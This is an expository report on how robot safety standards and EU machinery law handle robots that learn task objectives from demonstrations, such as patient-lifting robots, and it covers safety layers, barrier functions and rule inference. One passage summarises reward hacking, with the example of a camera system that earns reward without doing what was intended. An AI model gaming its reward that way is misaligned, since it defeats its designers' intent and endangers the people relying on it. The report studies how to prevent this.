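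ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and robots that physically assist people. ISO has been working on a revision that would extend it to service robots more generally, but *ARC-2* (November 2026), a paper on continuous compliance, still cites the 2014 edition.

That edition comes closer to addressing learned objectives than ISO 10218 does, because it treats a robot's incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard. The maker has to ensure that wrong decisions don't create an unacceptable risk, either by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting their effects. This includes decisions that follow from a badly learned reward. But the standard gives no test for whether a reward is right, and in practice a maker will find it much easier to limit the effects.

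A task that a carer teaches at home is difficult to fit into this scheme. The maker carries out the risk assessment before sale, for a stated use and stated limits. If the assessment covers folding laundry and the carer teaches the robot to help someone out of a chair, the assessment no longer describes what the robot does. The maker can forbid such uses in the instructions but also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a carer who has taught the robot to fold towels might well try to teach it other tasks.

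Even ISO 13482 may not cover the hospital robot. The standard excludes robots that are medical devices, and regulators in the United States and the European Union treat many ordinary patient hoists as medical devices. A patient-lifting robot could therefore fall outside both the industrial standard and the personal care standard, though its maker could still borrow methods from both.

Humanoids raise a different problem because the usual response to danger is to cut the power or stop the machine, and a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, along with any patient it is carrying. In 2025 ISO began drafting ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they use legs or wheels. Standards writers have to decide what counts as a safe state for such a machine before they can assign a performance level to the function that reaches it.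 The draft is for industrial robots, so the makers of a hospital humanoid would again have to borrow from it.

### Where the learned reward fits

The robot standards do not specify how to treat the learning itself. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), addresses it directly, but contains guidance rather than requirements, so a maker can't be certified against it. The report notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it.

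The report includes an example classification scheme. One half of it sorts what the AI does into *usage levels* from A1 to D. The last column gives examples of these levels for patient lifting.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A neural network decides when to trigger the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A neural network checks a force sensor for faults |
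| B1, B2 | Used only while developing a safety-related system | AI software helps engineers design the stop |
| C | Not part of a safety function, but can affect one indirectly | The learned reward affects how often the stop has to act |
| D | Not part of a safety function, and cannot affect one | A neural network chooses the robot's greeting |

The other half of the scheme classifies technology by how well engineers can check it. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II technology can't fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference. No known methods are sufficient for Class III.

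A reward with two readable weights might qualify as Class I, because TR 5469 allows existing standards to apply when engineers can analyse and verify the learned parameters afterwards. Engineers could verify that the software applies the weights correctly, but not that the nurse would agree with the weights, so the class depends on whether "verify" includes checking the nurse's agreement. A neural-network reward would probably be Class II or III, where TR 5469 puts deep learning models. The code that runs the network could still be Class I, because each element of a system has its own class.

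The usage level depends on the rest of the robot. If only the learned reward prevents the robot from bending the patient's neck too far, the reward is effectively a safety function, at level A1. A sensible maker would add a conventional force limit, which would move the reward to level C.

Level C still matters for safety, because the reward affects how often the robot needs its protective stop. Suppose the stop fails one time in 10,000 when the robot needs it. A gentle robot that needs the stop once in 10,000 lifts will overload a patient's neck once in 100 million lifts. A robot with a worse reward might need the stop once in 100 lifts, and would then overload a neck once in a million. Both stops would receive the same certificate because they are equally reliable.

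Level D would require enough separation that no rewarded behavior could affect the safety functions. That is plausible for a robot behind a fence but much harder to achieve for one that holds a patient, since even a perfectly timed stop can leave the patient in a bad position.

The distinction also determines whether the robot can learn after sale. In the example scheme, levels A1 to C permit learning only during development, while level D also permits it in operation. A maker who trains the reward in the factory and freezes it can use level C, and could arguably treat each factory update as a new round of development. A nurse who teaches the robot a new lift on the ward changes a safety-relevant reward while the robot is in service, and no level in the scheme covers that.

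TR 5469 notes that engineers can't trace a particular behaviour to a requirement without a written specification. It also notes that adding data to reduce one risk may interfere with measures against another. For example, ten extra demonstrations of careful neck support might also teach the robot to lift more slowly, which would leave a breathless patient lying flat for longer.

The report also covers *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Its example is a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people, so it follows the same people and misses what happens elsewhere. One remedy the report suggests is an independent system that checks whether the first earned its reward as intended. For patient lifting, this would require a second, trustworthy measure of a good lift, and if the maker had such a measure, it could have used it to train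 the robot.

The report's scope is also limited to AI in guards and protective devices. It provides no method for AI in inherently safe design, where a reward that makes the robot lift gently in the first place arguably belongs.

### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to its project record. Another vote normally follows before publication, and drafts can still change.

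The series covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI used to develop safety functions. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, says engineers should use Part 1 together with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body, describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. The main change from TR 5469 for a maker would be a set of requirements that an assessor can check.

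Jelizaveta Konstantinova described the draft in a blog post for the Institution of Engineering and Technology after a session at the 2026 European Robotics Forum. The draft sets out a sequence of fault analysis, mitigation, testing, statistical assessment of performance, and monitoring. The faults it covers include gaps in the data, changes in conditions over time, limitations of the model, and problems in how the system interacts with its surroundings. For the statistical assessment, engineers have to use representative data and state how confident they are.

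This changes the approach by applying statistics to faults that IEC 61508 controls mainly through process. It would also help with some wrong objectives. For example, an analysis of gaps in the data should show that no nurse started from the doorway of the ward with the oxygen hose. It is less clear that the analysis would show that a nurse lifted slowly because of a sore shoulder, since the data could still be complete and representative.

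The draft also includes an AI monitor that detects in real time when performance gets worse. This is useful if the sheets become more slippery or a camera goes out of focus, but an objective that was wrong from the first day causes no decline for the monitor to detect. A statistical assessment based on a few hundred lifts can't show that a failure is as rare as PL d requires.

### The gap identified in 2014

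Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, pointed out a conflict between safety standards and robots that learn on the job. They examined plans for ISO/TS 15066, a then-unpublished specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The plans required the final hardware, software, workplace and task to be available for assessment before anyone used the robot. But a worker who teaches the robot a new task on the factory floor defines that task after the assessment.

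They added that assessing the demonstration does not replace assessing what the robot learns from it. In an earlier experiment, a robot learned to swing up a pendulum by watching a person, but its hand moved quite differently from the person's because its grip and hand structure were different. A robot could likewise learn an unsafe lift from a nurse's safe one. The teaching itself can also be dangerous, particularly with methods in which the robot tries bad actions to learn that they are bad.

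As a remedy, Eder and colleagues proposed doing part of the assessment while the robot is running. They drew on an earlier proposal for "just-in-time certification", in which engineers write safety requirements in a form that software can check, and a monitor blocks any behaviour that would violate them. The monitor has to check only what the robot is doing now, rather than the enormous number of things it might do. They also suggested putting safety constraints into the learning algorithm. They acknowledged that they had raised more questions than they answered.

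Later standards have closed part of this gap. ISO published TS 15066 in 2016, and most of it is now in ISO 10218-2 as requirements, so integrators can check a new task against numerical limits on contact. The 2025 edition also recognises software limits on the robot's position and monitored limits on its speed as safety functions. These are rather simple versions of the runtime monitors that Eder and colleagues wanted. TR 5469 describes more elaborate monitors, including some for AI.

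The conflict over timing remains. ISO 10218-2 now explicitly covers changes to the application, but it requires another assessment when they occur, and a person still has to carry that out. TR 5469 would let a robot learn in service only if the learning can't affect a safety function. Eder and colleagues also pointed out that people differ in how much force they can tolerate, and suggested calibrating a robot to the person who works with it. The contact limits in ISO 10218-2 vary by body region but come from research on healthy adults, so a frail patient may bruise at forces well below them.

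Just-in-time certification wouldn't completely close the gap for learned objectives even if it worked perfectly, because it checks behaviour against requirements that are already written down. The robot that lifts too quickly could satisfy all those requirements.

### Are conventional safety functions enough?

Some standards writers consider the existing framework sufficient. In ISO/TR 22100-5, a short report on machine learning in machinery, ISO (2021) concluded that the ISO 12100 method can "completely" address the risks of AI, as long as the machine stays within limits its manufacturer has set.

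One of its examples is a laser cutter that learns how to remove finished parts from a metal sheet. When its first attempt fails and another succeeds, the machine records the result and can share it with every other machine of the same type. Guards keep people away from the cutting table, so a wrong lesson puts nobody at risk and no additional safety measures are needed. A second example is a driverless truck that uses AI to choose its route and speed in a factory where people walk. This adds risk, so the maker sets a boundary and a maximum speed, and fits sensors that slow or stop the truck when someone is near.

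In both examples, the safety functions are conventional and the objective doesn't need a certificate. The laser cutter could learn an absurd objective and waste a lot of metal without hurting anyone. This approach also lets makers improve their machines continually, which would be impossible if every new lesson required a new assessment.

But the conclusion is narrower than the word "completely" suggests. ISO excludes machines that learn to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, as well as AI in the safety functions. Simple measures also make both examples safe, either keeping people away from the machine or stopping it before it touches them. A patient-lifting robot can't rely on these measures because it has to touch the patient.

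The objection is that conventional safety functions leave the task objective unassessed. Suppose the protective stop acts when the force on the patient's neck reaches 50 newtons, while a good nurse never exceeds 10. A robot that applies 45 newtons on every lift never triggers the stop. It would repeatedly hurt patients with no dangerous failure on record, and an assessor could still correctly confirm that the stop meets PL e.

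Supporters of the existing framework can reasonably reply that ISO 12100 requires the maker to consider every hazard, including those of normal operation. If a force of 45 newtons causes injury, the maker was wrong to allow it in the risk assessment and should lower the limit to, say, 15 newtons. This approach works whenever engineers can express the harm as a limit on something the robot can measure.

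The answer is weaker when the right action depends on a trade-off. A patient who is slipping may need a firm grip that would be harmful in a routine lift, and a patient who can't breathe lying down may need to be lifted faster than usual. A limit loose enough for these emergencies permits rough handling the rest of the time, and one tight enough for routine lifts may cause a fall. Engineers can write separate limits for the cases they foresee. In other cases, the robot's action will depend on its learned weights, which therefore affect safety even though they aren't part of any safety function.

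The standards therefore provide good evidence about the robot's protective functions, but much less about how well it chooses actions within the limits those functions enforce. This hardly matters for the laser cutter but matters a great deal for the patient-lifting robot. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) describes a similar gap for AI in general, between the methods used to build it and those that conventional safety standards recommend, and says that makers will have to fill this gap with alternative safety arguments. It also notes that AI has no generally agreed norms for good safety practice. A maker and an assessor may therefore have to agree on what such an argument should contain before either can say whether the robot passes.

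## Can safety limits outside the learned reward carry the certificate?

Robot makers often avoid certifying a learned objective by certifying a fixed *safety layer* around it, which checks each command and blocks or replaces any that would break a limit. They can then retrain the reward without changing the layer. This works well for hazards that engineers can express as a distance, a speed or a force, but the patient-lifting robot also has other kinds of hazards. Some researchers try to learn the missing limits from demonstrations, which brings back much of the original problem.

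### A simple controller that can take over

The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*. A complex controller, such as a policy trained on a learned reward, normally runs the machine. A monitor watches the machine's state and switches to a simpler backup controller before the machine reaches a state where the backup couldn't keep it safe. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the complex controller.

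Camus (2019), in *Assessment of the certifiability for the relevant standards*, recommended a generalised version with two channels for self-driving cars, because traditional safety standards assume explicit requirements that nobody can write for software that recognises objects in camera images. The primary channel plans a long journey and may use AI. The safing channel uses simple physics to work out a short manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, so engineers can develop it under existing standards.

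Camus also warned that certification applies to the complete system, including sensors and actuators, and called perception probably the weakest part. If the cameras miss a visitor, the monitor won't switch to the backup, however carefully engineers verified both.

### Distance, speed and force

*Speed and separation monitoring* protects people who walk near a robot by making it begin stopping while it still has enough space to finish. Suppose a nurse and a robot approach each other, the nurse at 1.6 m per second and the robot at 0.5 m per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop. In that time the nurse covers 0.64 m, while the robot covers 0.05 m before it brakes and about 0.08 m while braking. With 0.1 m added for sensor error, the robot must begin stopping when the nurse is about 0.87 m away.

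The robot has to touch the patient, so a minimum distance can't protect them. Engineers set limits on contact force instead, such as the one on the patient's neck.

A *control barrier function* is a more general tool. It assigns each state x a number B(x), which is negative in every unsafe state and zero or more in the states where the machine may operate. The layer permits only actions that satisfy

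dB/dt + αB ≥ 0

Here dB/dt is how fast B changes under the action, and α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of B.) When B is large, the machine is allowed to move towards danger quickly. As B nears zero, the machine has to slow its approach, and at zero B can't fall any further.

For example, suppose the robot carries a patient straight towards a wall at speed v. The wall is a distance d away, and the robot can brake at up to b. Its stopping distance is v²/2b, so a suitable barrier function is the space left over after an emergency stop:

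B = d − v²/2b

If u is the robot's acceleration, the barrier condition becomes u ≤ b(αB/v − 1). The table gives the limits on u for v = 1 m/s, b = 1 m/s² and α = 1.

| Distance to wall | B | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 | +1.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | −0.5 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1.0 m/s² |

If the learned policy commands an acceleration of +0.5 m/s² at a distance of 1 m, the layer substitutes the nearest permitted value and the robot brakes at 0.5 m/s². Full braking satisfies the condition whenever B is zero or more, so the layer always has a permitted action. Designers have to prove this for each barrier function.

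The guarantee also depends on b. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 1 m to stop. At 0.75 m from the wall, the layer still calculates a positive B, but even with full braking the robot hits the wall at 0.5 m/s.

Writing a suitable B by hand is hard for a robot with many joints, so researchers train neural networks to compute it. They must then prove that the network satisfies the barrier condition everywhere. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, point out that this work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten grid points per dimension, a seven-dimensional state space needs ten million points, while a single path through it needs about ten. Their monitor therefore checks only the region the machine could soon reach. If it observes the machine every 0.1 seconds and the fail-safe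 takes 0.5 seconds, it must check 0.7 seconds ahead and finish within 0.1 seconds. They report minimal overhead on a satellite rendezvous task.

The monitor needs no access to the controller, so a maker could update the learned policy and keep the same monitor. But the method takes the machine's dynamics and the list of unsafe states as given. And because the monitor checks the machine during use, a certifier wouldn't know before sale how often the machine will need its fail-safe.

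### A car with a learned reward

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that combined a learned reward with a fixed safety filter and drove on the busy Las Vegas Strip. Conventional software generates 50 to 150 possible paths along the planned route, from hard braking to moderate acceleration. The filter removes unsafe paths, and the learned reward, a neural network, scores the rest. The network learned from about 556 hours of human driving, so the experiment is evidence about safety layers but not about learning from a few demonstrations.

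For each path, the filter calculates what would happen if the car followed it for one second and then braked firmly, while all other vehicles braked even harder. It rejects the path if the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 m. A trained operator sat in the car to take over if it drove unsafely or reached a situation the system wasn't designed for, such as a construction zone.

| | Without filter | With filter |
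|---|---|---|
| Length of drive | 11 miles | 8.5 miles |
| Driven autonomously | 8.8 miles | 6.9 miles |
| Takeovers for undesired behaviour | 2 | 0 |

These drives are too short to show that the filter helped. If it made no difference, there would still be about a 31% chance of both takeovers happening in the unfiltered miles. After 6.9 filtered miles without a takeover, the 95% upper limit on the takeover rate is still one every 2.3 miles.

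Simulation provides better evidence. On 3,000 recorded scenarios, the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001 and the tailgating rate from 0.017 to 0.006, while the scores for comfort and progress fell slightly. Some collisions may have remained because the other simulated vehicles replayed recorded movements and couldn't react to the car.

Safety checks also affected the reward. During training, the software discarded generated paths that might be unsafe, then matched each human drive to the most similar remaining path. When the researchers left the discarded paths in, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036. A maker who changes such checks may therefore have to retrain and retest the reward, even though the checks and the reward look like separate components.

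### Hazards that a layer cannot express

The table shows which hazards a limit on measured quantities can prevent.

| Hazard | Can a fixed layer prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The robot runs into a visitor | Yes, by monitoring distance and speed |
| The robot presses too hard on the patient's neck | Yes, if the force limit suits the patient |
| The robot lifts the wrong patient | Only with a separate identity check |
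| A surgical robot cuts an artery instead of a duct | Only if software can reliably tell them apart |
| The robot stops while the patient can't breathe | No, if the layer's only response is to stop |

A robot can lift the wrong patient gently, slowly and without touching anyone else. Engineers who foresee this hazard can make the robot scan a wristband before it lifts. But each such check covers one foreseen mistake, and the safety layer has no general way to identify the right patient.

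Cutting the wrong tissue is harder to prevent. Yee and colleagues' surgical robot could cut the wrong structure while keeping the instrument well within its 5 mm limit. When SRT-H began to clip two tubes instead of one, a limit on force or speed would probably not have caught the mistake either. To catch such mistakes, a safety layer would need software that recognises tissue in camera images. That software would almost certainly be a neural network, so the safety layer would contain a learned part that needs its own certificate.

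Stopping is a reasonable fallback for most cars, but not for a robot holding a patient in the air. The backup controller could lower the patient onto the bed instead, unless the bed has moved or the patient can't breathe lying flat. In those cases, it might have to finish the transfer quickly and accept more pressure on the patient's back. A backup that chooses well among these options has to make the same trade-off between speed and pressure as the learned reward.

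A layer also can't show that the machine is useful. Camus notes that a car could always drive at 5 km/h for safety, but that customers wouldn't accept it.

### Inferring limits from what experts avoid

Some of the missing limits exist only in experts' practice. *Constraint inference* tries to recover them from demonstrations as prohibitions, separately from the reward.

A prohibition is easier to reuse on a new task than a penalty. On the ward with the oxygen hose, a penalty of 8 keeps the robot off the hose only while the detour earns more total reward than crossing. If a new task has a large reward for arriving quickly, the robot may cross. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of failure in a driving simulator. Policies trained by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed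 limits and following distances. They broke the limits much more often on a new task, probably because the learned penalties were no longer the right size.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) infer prohibitions from the shortcuts that experts don't take. Suppose a nurse starts at the doorway of the ward and wants to enter as few squares as possible. The direct route enters only two squares, the hose and the wheelchair, but the nurse goes round the bed and enters six, so the direct route must break a rule. The nurse's route also enters the wheelchair square, so the forbidden square must be the hose.

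This reasoning works only if the software is given, in advance, what the expert is minimising and how the machine moves. It can allow for imperfect experts only if someone can say how imperfect they are. The detour proves nothing if the nurse's routes may be up to three times as long as necessary.

Chou and colleagues prove that their method can recover a guaranteed part of the forbidden region. Every square the software marks is forbidden, but some unmarked squares may be forbidden too. A safety layer needs the opposite guarantee, that every forbidden square is marked. The same researchers extended the approach to a robot arm with seven joints and a quadrotor drone in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019).

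Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank possible prohibitions by probability. They ask how often an expert without the prohibition would have broken it. If that share is m, and none of N demonstrations breaks it, adding the prohibition makes the recordings more probable by a factor of

(1 / (1 − m))ᴺ

If an unconstrained nurse would cross the hose on 40% of trips, forbidding the crossing makes five trips that avoid it about 13 times as likely. For a square that the nurse would enter on only 1% of trips, a prohibition makes five such trips 1.05 times as likely. Even that small increase improves the fit, so an unrestricted search would forbid everything the expert never did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one prohibition at a time and stopping when the next would improve the fit too little.

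The choice of stopping point matters most when there are few demonstrations. In a simulated grid, with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the software could match the expert's behaviour closely while inferring many false prohibitions. The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The software found the obstacle but also marked three squares of open floor as forbidden.

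Lindner and colleagues instead work out what is permitted. They describe each expert's behaviour by its average feature totals, and assume that every limit applies to a weighted sum of those totals. If two ways of lifting are within such a limit, so is any mixture of them. The quick lift in the earlier example has 5 units of progress and 4 of pressure, and the slow one has 4 and 1. If both are safe, an equal mixture of them, with averages of 4.5 and 2.5, is safe too. The software treats any policy whose totals fall outside the range of such mixtures as forbidden.

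This errs toward caution, as a safety layer should, and the software doesn't need to be given each expert's goal. But the limits apply to averages, so a robot could stay within a limit on average pressure and still squeeze one patient dangerously hard, unless a feature records peak pressure.

The averages also come from a limited number of recordings. Suppose there are four features, one limit, ten experts and a discount factor of 0.95. The formula that Lindner and colleagues prove then requires 21,193 recordings from each expert for 95% confidence that any violation of the limit is at most 0.1.

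In the driving simulator, the method needed about 200 demonstrations before the car drove both safely and well, though far fewer were enough to produce safe policies. When the software couldn't find a policy within the permitted range, it used a safe default that waited before the intersection and achieved nothing.

### Rules about order

Some requirements concern the order of events, such as locking the wheelchair's brake before lifting the patient. *Linear temporal logic* can express these by adding words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to true-or-false statements. The brake requirement becomes "no lift until the brake is locked".

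Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, argue that such rules are often better to learn than rewards. In their example, a robot has to reach a charger without touching lava, and if it has been in water, it has to dry itself before charging. A reward that depends only on the robot's current square can't express the drying requirement. They also learned a reward for the simpler task of charging and avoiding lava. It worked on the original map but sent the robot through the lava after they removed one charger. Rules are also easier to combine, because joining two with "and" requires the robot to obey both.

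To choose among candidate rules, their software compares how often the demonstrations obey a rule with how often random behaviour would. If all n demonstrations obey the rule, and random behaviour would obey it with probability q, the rule's score is

(1/q)ⁿ

If some demonstrations break the rule, a longer version of the formula lowers the score.

Suppose a nurse demonstrates three transfers, each time locking the wheelchair's brake, lowering the bed rail and then lifting the patient. The brake and the rail must both be done before the lift, but the nurse does the brake first only because the wheelchair is nearer the door. In the table, random behaviour produces all six possible orders equally often, and in the fourth transfer a colleague lowers the rail first.

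| Candidate rule | Chance of obeying it at random | Score after three transfers | Score after the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake before lift | 1/2 | 8 | 16 |
| Brake and rail before lift, in either order | 1/3 | 27 | 81 |
| Brake, then rail, then lift | 1/6 | 216 | 27 |

After three transfers, the software ranks the strictest rule highest, and that rule includes the nurse's habit. Each further transfer in the same order doubles that rule's lead over the real requirement. One transfer in a different order is enough to reverse the ranking, but that may never happen if every nurse comes in through the same door.

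Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, found a habit of this kind in real data. Six people set a dinner table a total of 71 times. The true rules covered which pieces to place, keeping the wrists away from a centrepiece, and putting down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With one choice of prior, the software added a rule that the fork must come before the spoon, which only four of the 71 demonstrations broke. A random sample of ten demonstrations would have had a 54% chance of including none of those four. With a different prior, the correct rules were always among the software's top five candidates, so the result also depends on what the designers expect rules to look like.

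Shah and colleagues point out that extra ordering rules restrict a task without causing the robot to do it wrongly. That is true when the robot is placing forks and spoons, but on a ward an extra rule could delay urgent help. If a patient's arm were trapped in the bed rail, a robot with the strictest rule in the table would have to lock the wheelchair's brake before lowering the rail.

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) proposes that the software instead keep several candidate rules and their probabilities. The robot might then follow the most probable rule, satisfy as many rules as possible, or weight each rule by its probability. In a routine transfer, it can obey all three rules in the table without compromising the task. If the patient's arm is trapped, the rules conflict with what the patient needs, and someone has to decide which rules the robot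 may break.

### Reading, checking and running a learned rule

The main advantage of a logical rule is that people can review it. A nurse who reads "brake, then rail, then lift" can point out that the first two steps may happen in either order, but could hardly object to a particular weight in a neural network. Inferred rules may also help engineers get started, since Camus observes that many find formal properties hard to write and are more comfortable describing how a system works than what it must achieve.

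Once experts have approved a rule, software can use it directly. A verification program can check whether any sequence of steps in a robot's plan would break the rule, and a monitor can check for violations during each lift. Testers can use the rule to pass or fail recorded trials.

The 2026 research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* puts a Simplex-style layer around learned components and uses large AI models to help draft specifications. It says that before anyone relies on a draft, engineers must check whether it is well formed, can be satisfied, agrees with observed behaviour and traces back to a system requirement. The strictest rule about the brake and the rail would pass the first three checks but fail the last, because nobody could name a requirement that explains why the brake must come before the rail.

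*Structuring learning from demonstration to support verifiable robot control* (2026) argues that engineers can best establish how a robot taught by demonstration will work and fail if the learning software uses suitably structured models and takes explicit input from experts or users. Its examples come from a humanoid that assists people.

A rule is only as reliable as the sensors used to check its terms. For example, a monitor may have to judge whether the brake is locked from a camera's view of a small lever. The research agenda recommends that perception software report uncertainty and return "unknown" when it can't determine the answer. A cautious monitor would then treat a brake in an unknown state as unlocked and prevent the lift.

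Review becomes more important as machines learn from fewer demonstrations. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes software that can identify a task's rules from only one or two expert demonstrations. So few demonstrations are unlikely to include an exception that would show whether a behavior is a habit or a requirement.

Experts also rarely demonstrate failures or emergencies, so the rules that matter most for safety may get almost no support from the data. Consider the rule "if the patient grabs the rail, stop pulling". If patients grab the rail in one lift in 1,000, even random behaviour obeys the rule at least 99.9% of the time. After 100 ordinary lifts, the rule's score is at most 1.1, barely better than the score for having no rule.

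A maker can add examples of failure. The method that Shah and colleagues used for table setting also accepts demonstrations that an expert has marked as unacceptable. They applied it to simulated air-combat exercises in which a mission commander judged whether each objective had been achieved. A hospital could stage bad lifts with a mannequin and have nurses label them. A bad label shows that the lift broke some rule but not which one, so the software may need many staged failures to isolate each rule. For a hazard that nurses already know about, asking them to write the rule is quicker.

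## What does European law require of a robot that its user teaches?

Before selling a robot, its maker can verify the protective stop and any fixed limits, but not an objective that a customer will teach the robot later. Two European Union laws deal with this problem. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets safety requirements for most factory robots, and the AI Act adds duties for some products that use AI. For machinery, a learning system needs outside assessment only if it performs a safety function, so checking a learned task objective is usually left to the manufacturer.

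Suppose a factory buys a robot arm that packs soap into boxes. A worker then uses ten demonstrations to teach it to take sheet-metal brackets off a conveyor and hang them on a rack. The robot infers a reward from the demonstrations. The brackets have sharp edges, and people walk past the rack.

If the patient-lifting robot is a medical device, medical-device law takes precedence over the Machinery Regulation for the risks that medical-device law covers more specifically.

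### When an outside body has to assess the machine

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires the manufacturer to assess the machine's risks, design it to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, compile technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity. The manufacturer can then attach the CE marking and sell the machine throughout the EU. For most machines, including an ordinary robot arm, the manufacturer does all this without an outside check.

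Annex I lists the exceptions. For products in Part A, an independent organisation called a *notified body* must always take part. Part A includes safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the notified body then assesses only those systems.

The manufacturer can choose how the notified body carries out the assessment. The body may examine the design, after which the manufacturer ensures that every unit matches it. Alternatively, the body may approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or inspect each machine.

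The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the signed text of the same law, explains this strictness. Self-evolving systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems, all of which may make harm more likely and more severe. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) had already raised the concern that makers might not be able to fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale.

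### Is a task objective a safety function?

Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety function serves to fulfil a protective measure that eliminates or reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. If the bracket robot has a conventional laser scanner that stops the arm when someone comes near, the scanner and the stop perform the safety function. The learned reward is for getting brackets onto the rack and performs no safety function, so no notified body has to examine it.

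The answer changes if the manufacturer removes the scanner because the robot has learned from its demonstrators to slow down near people. The reward is then part of a protective measure, and a notified body must assess it. If the manufacturer keeps the scanner and does not rely on the learned caution for safety, the same reward needs no outside assessment. The classification therefore depends on what the manufacturer relies on in its risk assessment. This sensibly encourages manufacturers to use conventional safety functions, but it also means an assessor may never examine an objective that affects how often the robot endangers people.

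Lawyers and engineers also disagree about what "self-evolving" means, because the Regulation doesn't define it. A robot that learns on site clearly evolves after sale. The harder case is a neural network that the maker trained in the factory and then froze. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, reads the term to include such a network. This reading would bring companies like Intertek more work, but it has some support in the law. The preamble excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can't learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense. The reasons for outside assessment, such as opacity and dependence on data, also apply to it. But the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" hardly fits a system that never changes.

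The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, which will not be legally binding, and published four chapters in autumn 2026 on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts. The software company IBF Solutions, which tracks the work in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, reports that by October the drafting group had not fully agreed on the text about AI in safety functions. A maker with a frozen network in a safety function would be wise to plan for assessment by a notified body.

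### Duties that cover the task objective

The requirements in Annex III apply whether or not a notified body takes part, and several affect the task objective. Errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations, and a badly learned reward is arguably such an error. Under the Regulation, if the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet in full, the manufacturer must get as close as possible.

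The machine must also prevent changes to its settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes that the machine or an operator makes during a learning phase. The worker's ten demonstrations change the robot's rules, so they fall under this requirement. The robot cannot reliably recognise a dangerous objective, so in practice the manufacturer has to put limits around the learning that keep the robot from hurting anyone if it learns one.

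Annex III has further rules for machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Unlike the rule on notified bodies, these apply whether or not the learned part performs a safety function. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, and the machine must not act outside its "defined task and movement space". A fixed limit on the arm's position can enforce the movement space. The task is harder to enforce, because a position limit can't distinguish soap from a bracket. It also matters how the manufacturer defines the task, since hanging brackets is outside "packing soap" but within "moving objects of up to 5 kg".

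The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards foreseeable at the time of sale that could arise from the way the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve. A company that advertises a robot as teachable must therefore assess how the robot might behave after users teach it, as well as how it behaves when it leaves the factory.

The rules on records are less helpful for a learned objective.

| What the machine must record | How long | Would it preserve the ten demonstrations? |
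|---|---|---|
| Versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and data about interventions | 5 years | Only if teaching counts as an intervention and the demonstrations as its data |
| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems | 1 year | No |
| Evidence of changes to the installed software or its configuration | No period stated | No, only evidence of a change |

After an accident, an investigator might find out which version of the stop software was running but not what the worker had shown the robot. Authorities can request source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. But the Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand, and the weights of a neural network don't fit that definition.

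Regardless of these details, authorities can make a manufacturer correct, withdraw or recall a machine that puts people at risk, even if it meets every requirement. They could use this power against a robot with a harmful objective, though probably only after someone had noticed the harm.

### When teaching makes the factory a manufacturer

Anyone who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change, made after sale or first use, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Dealing with that risk must also require either guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

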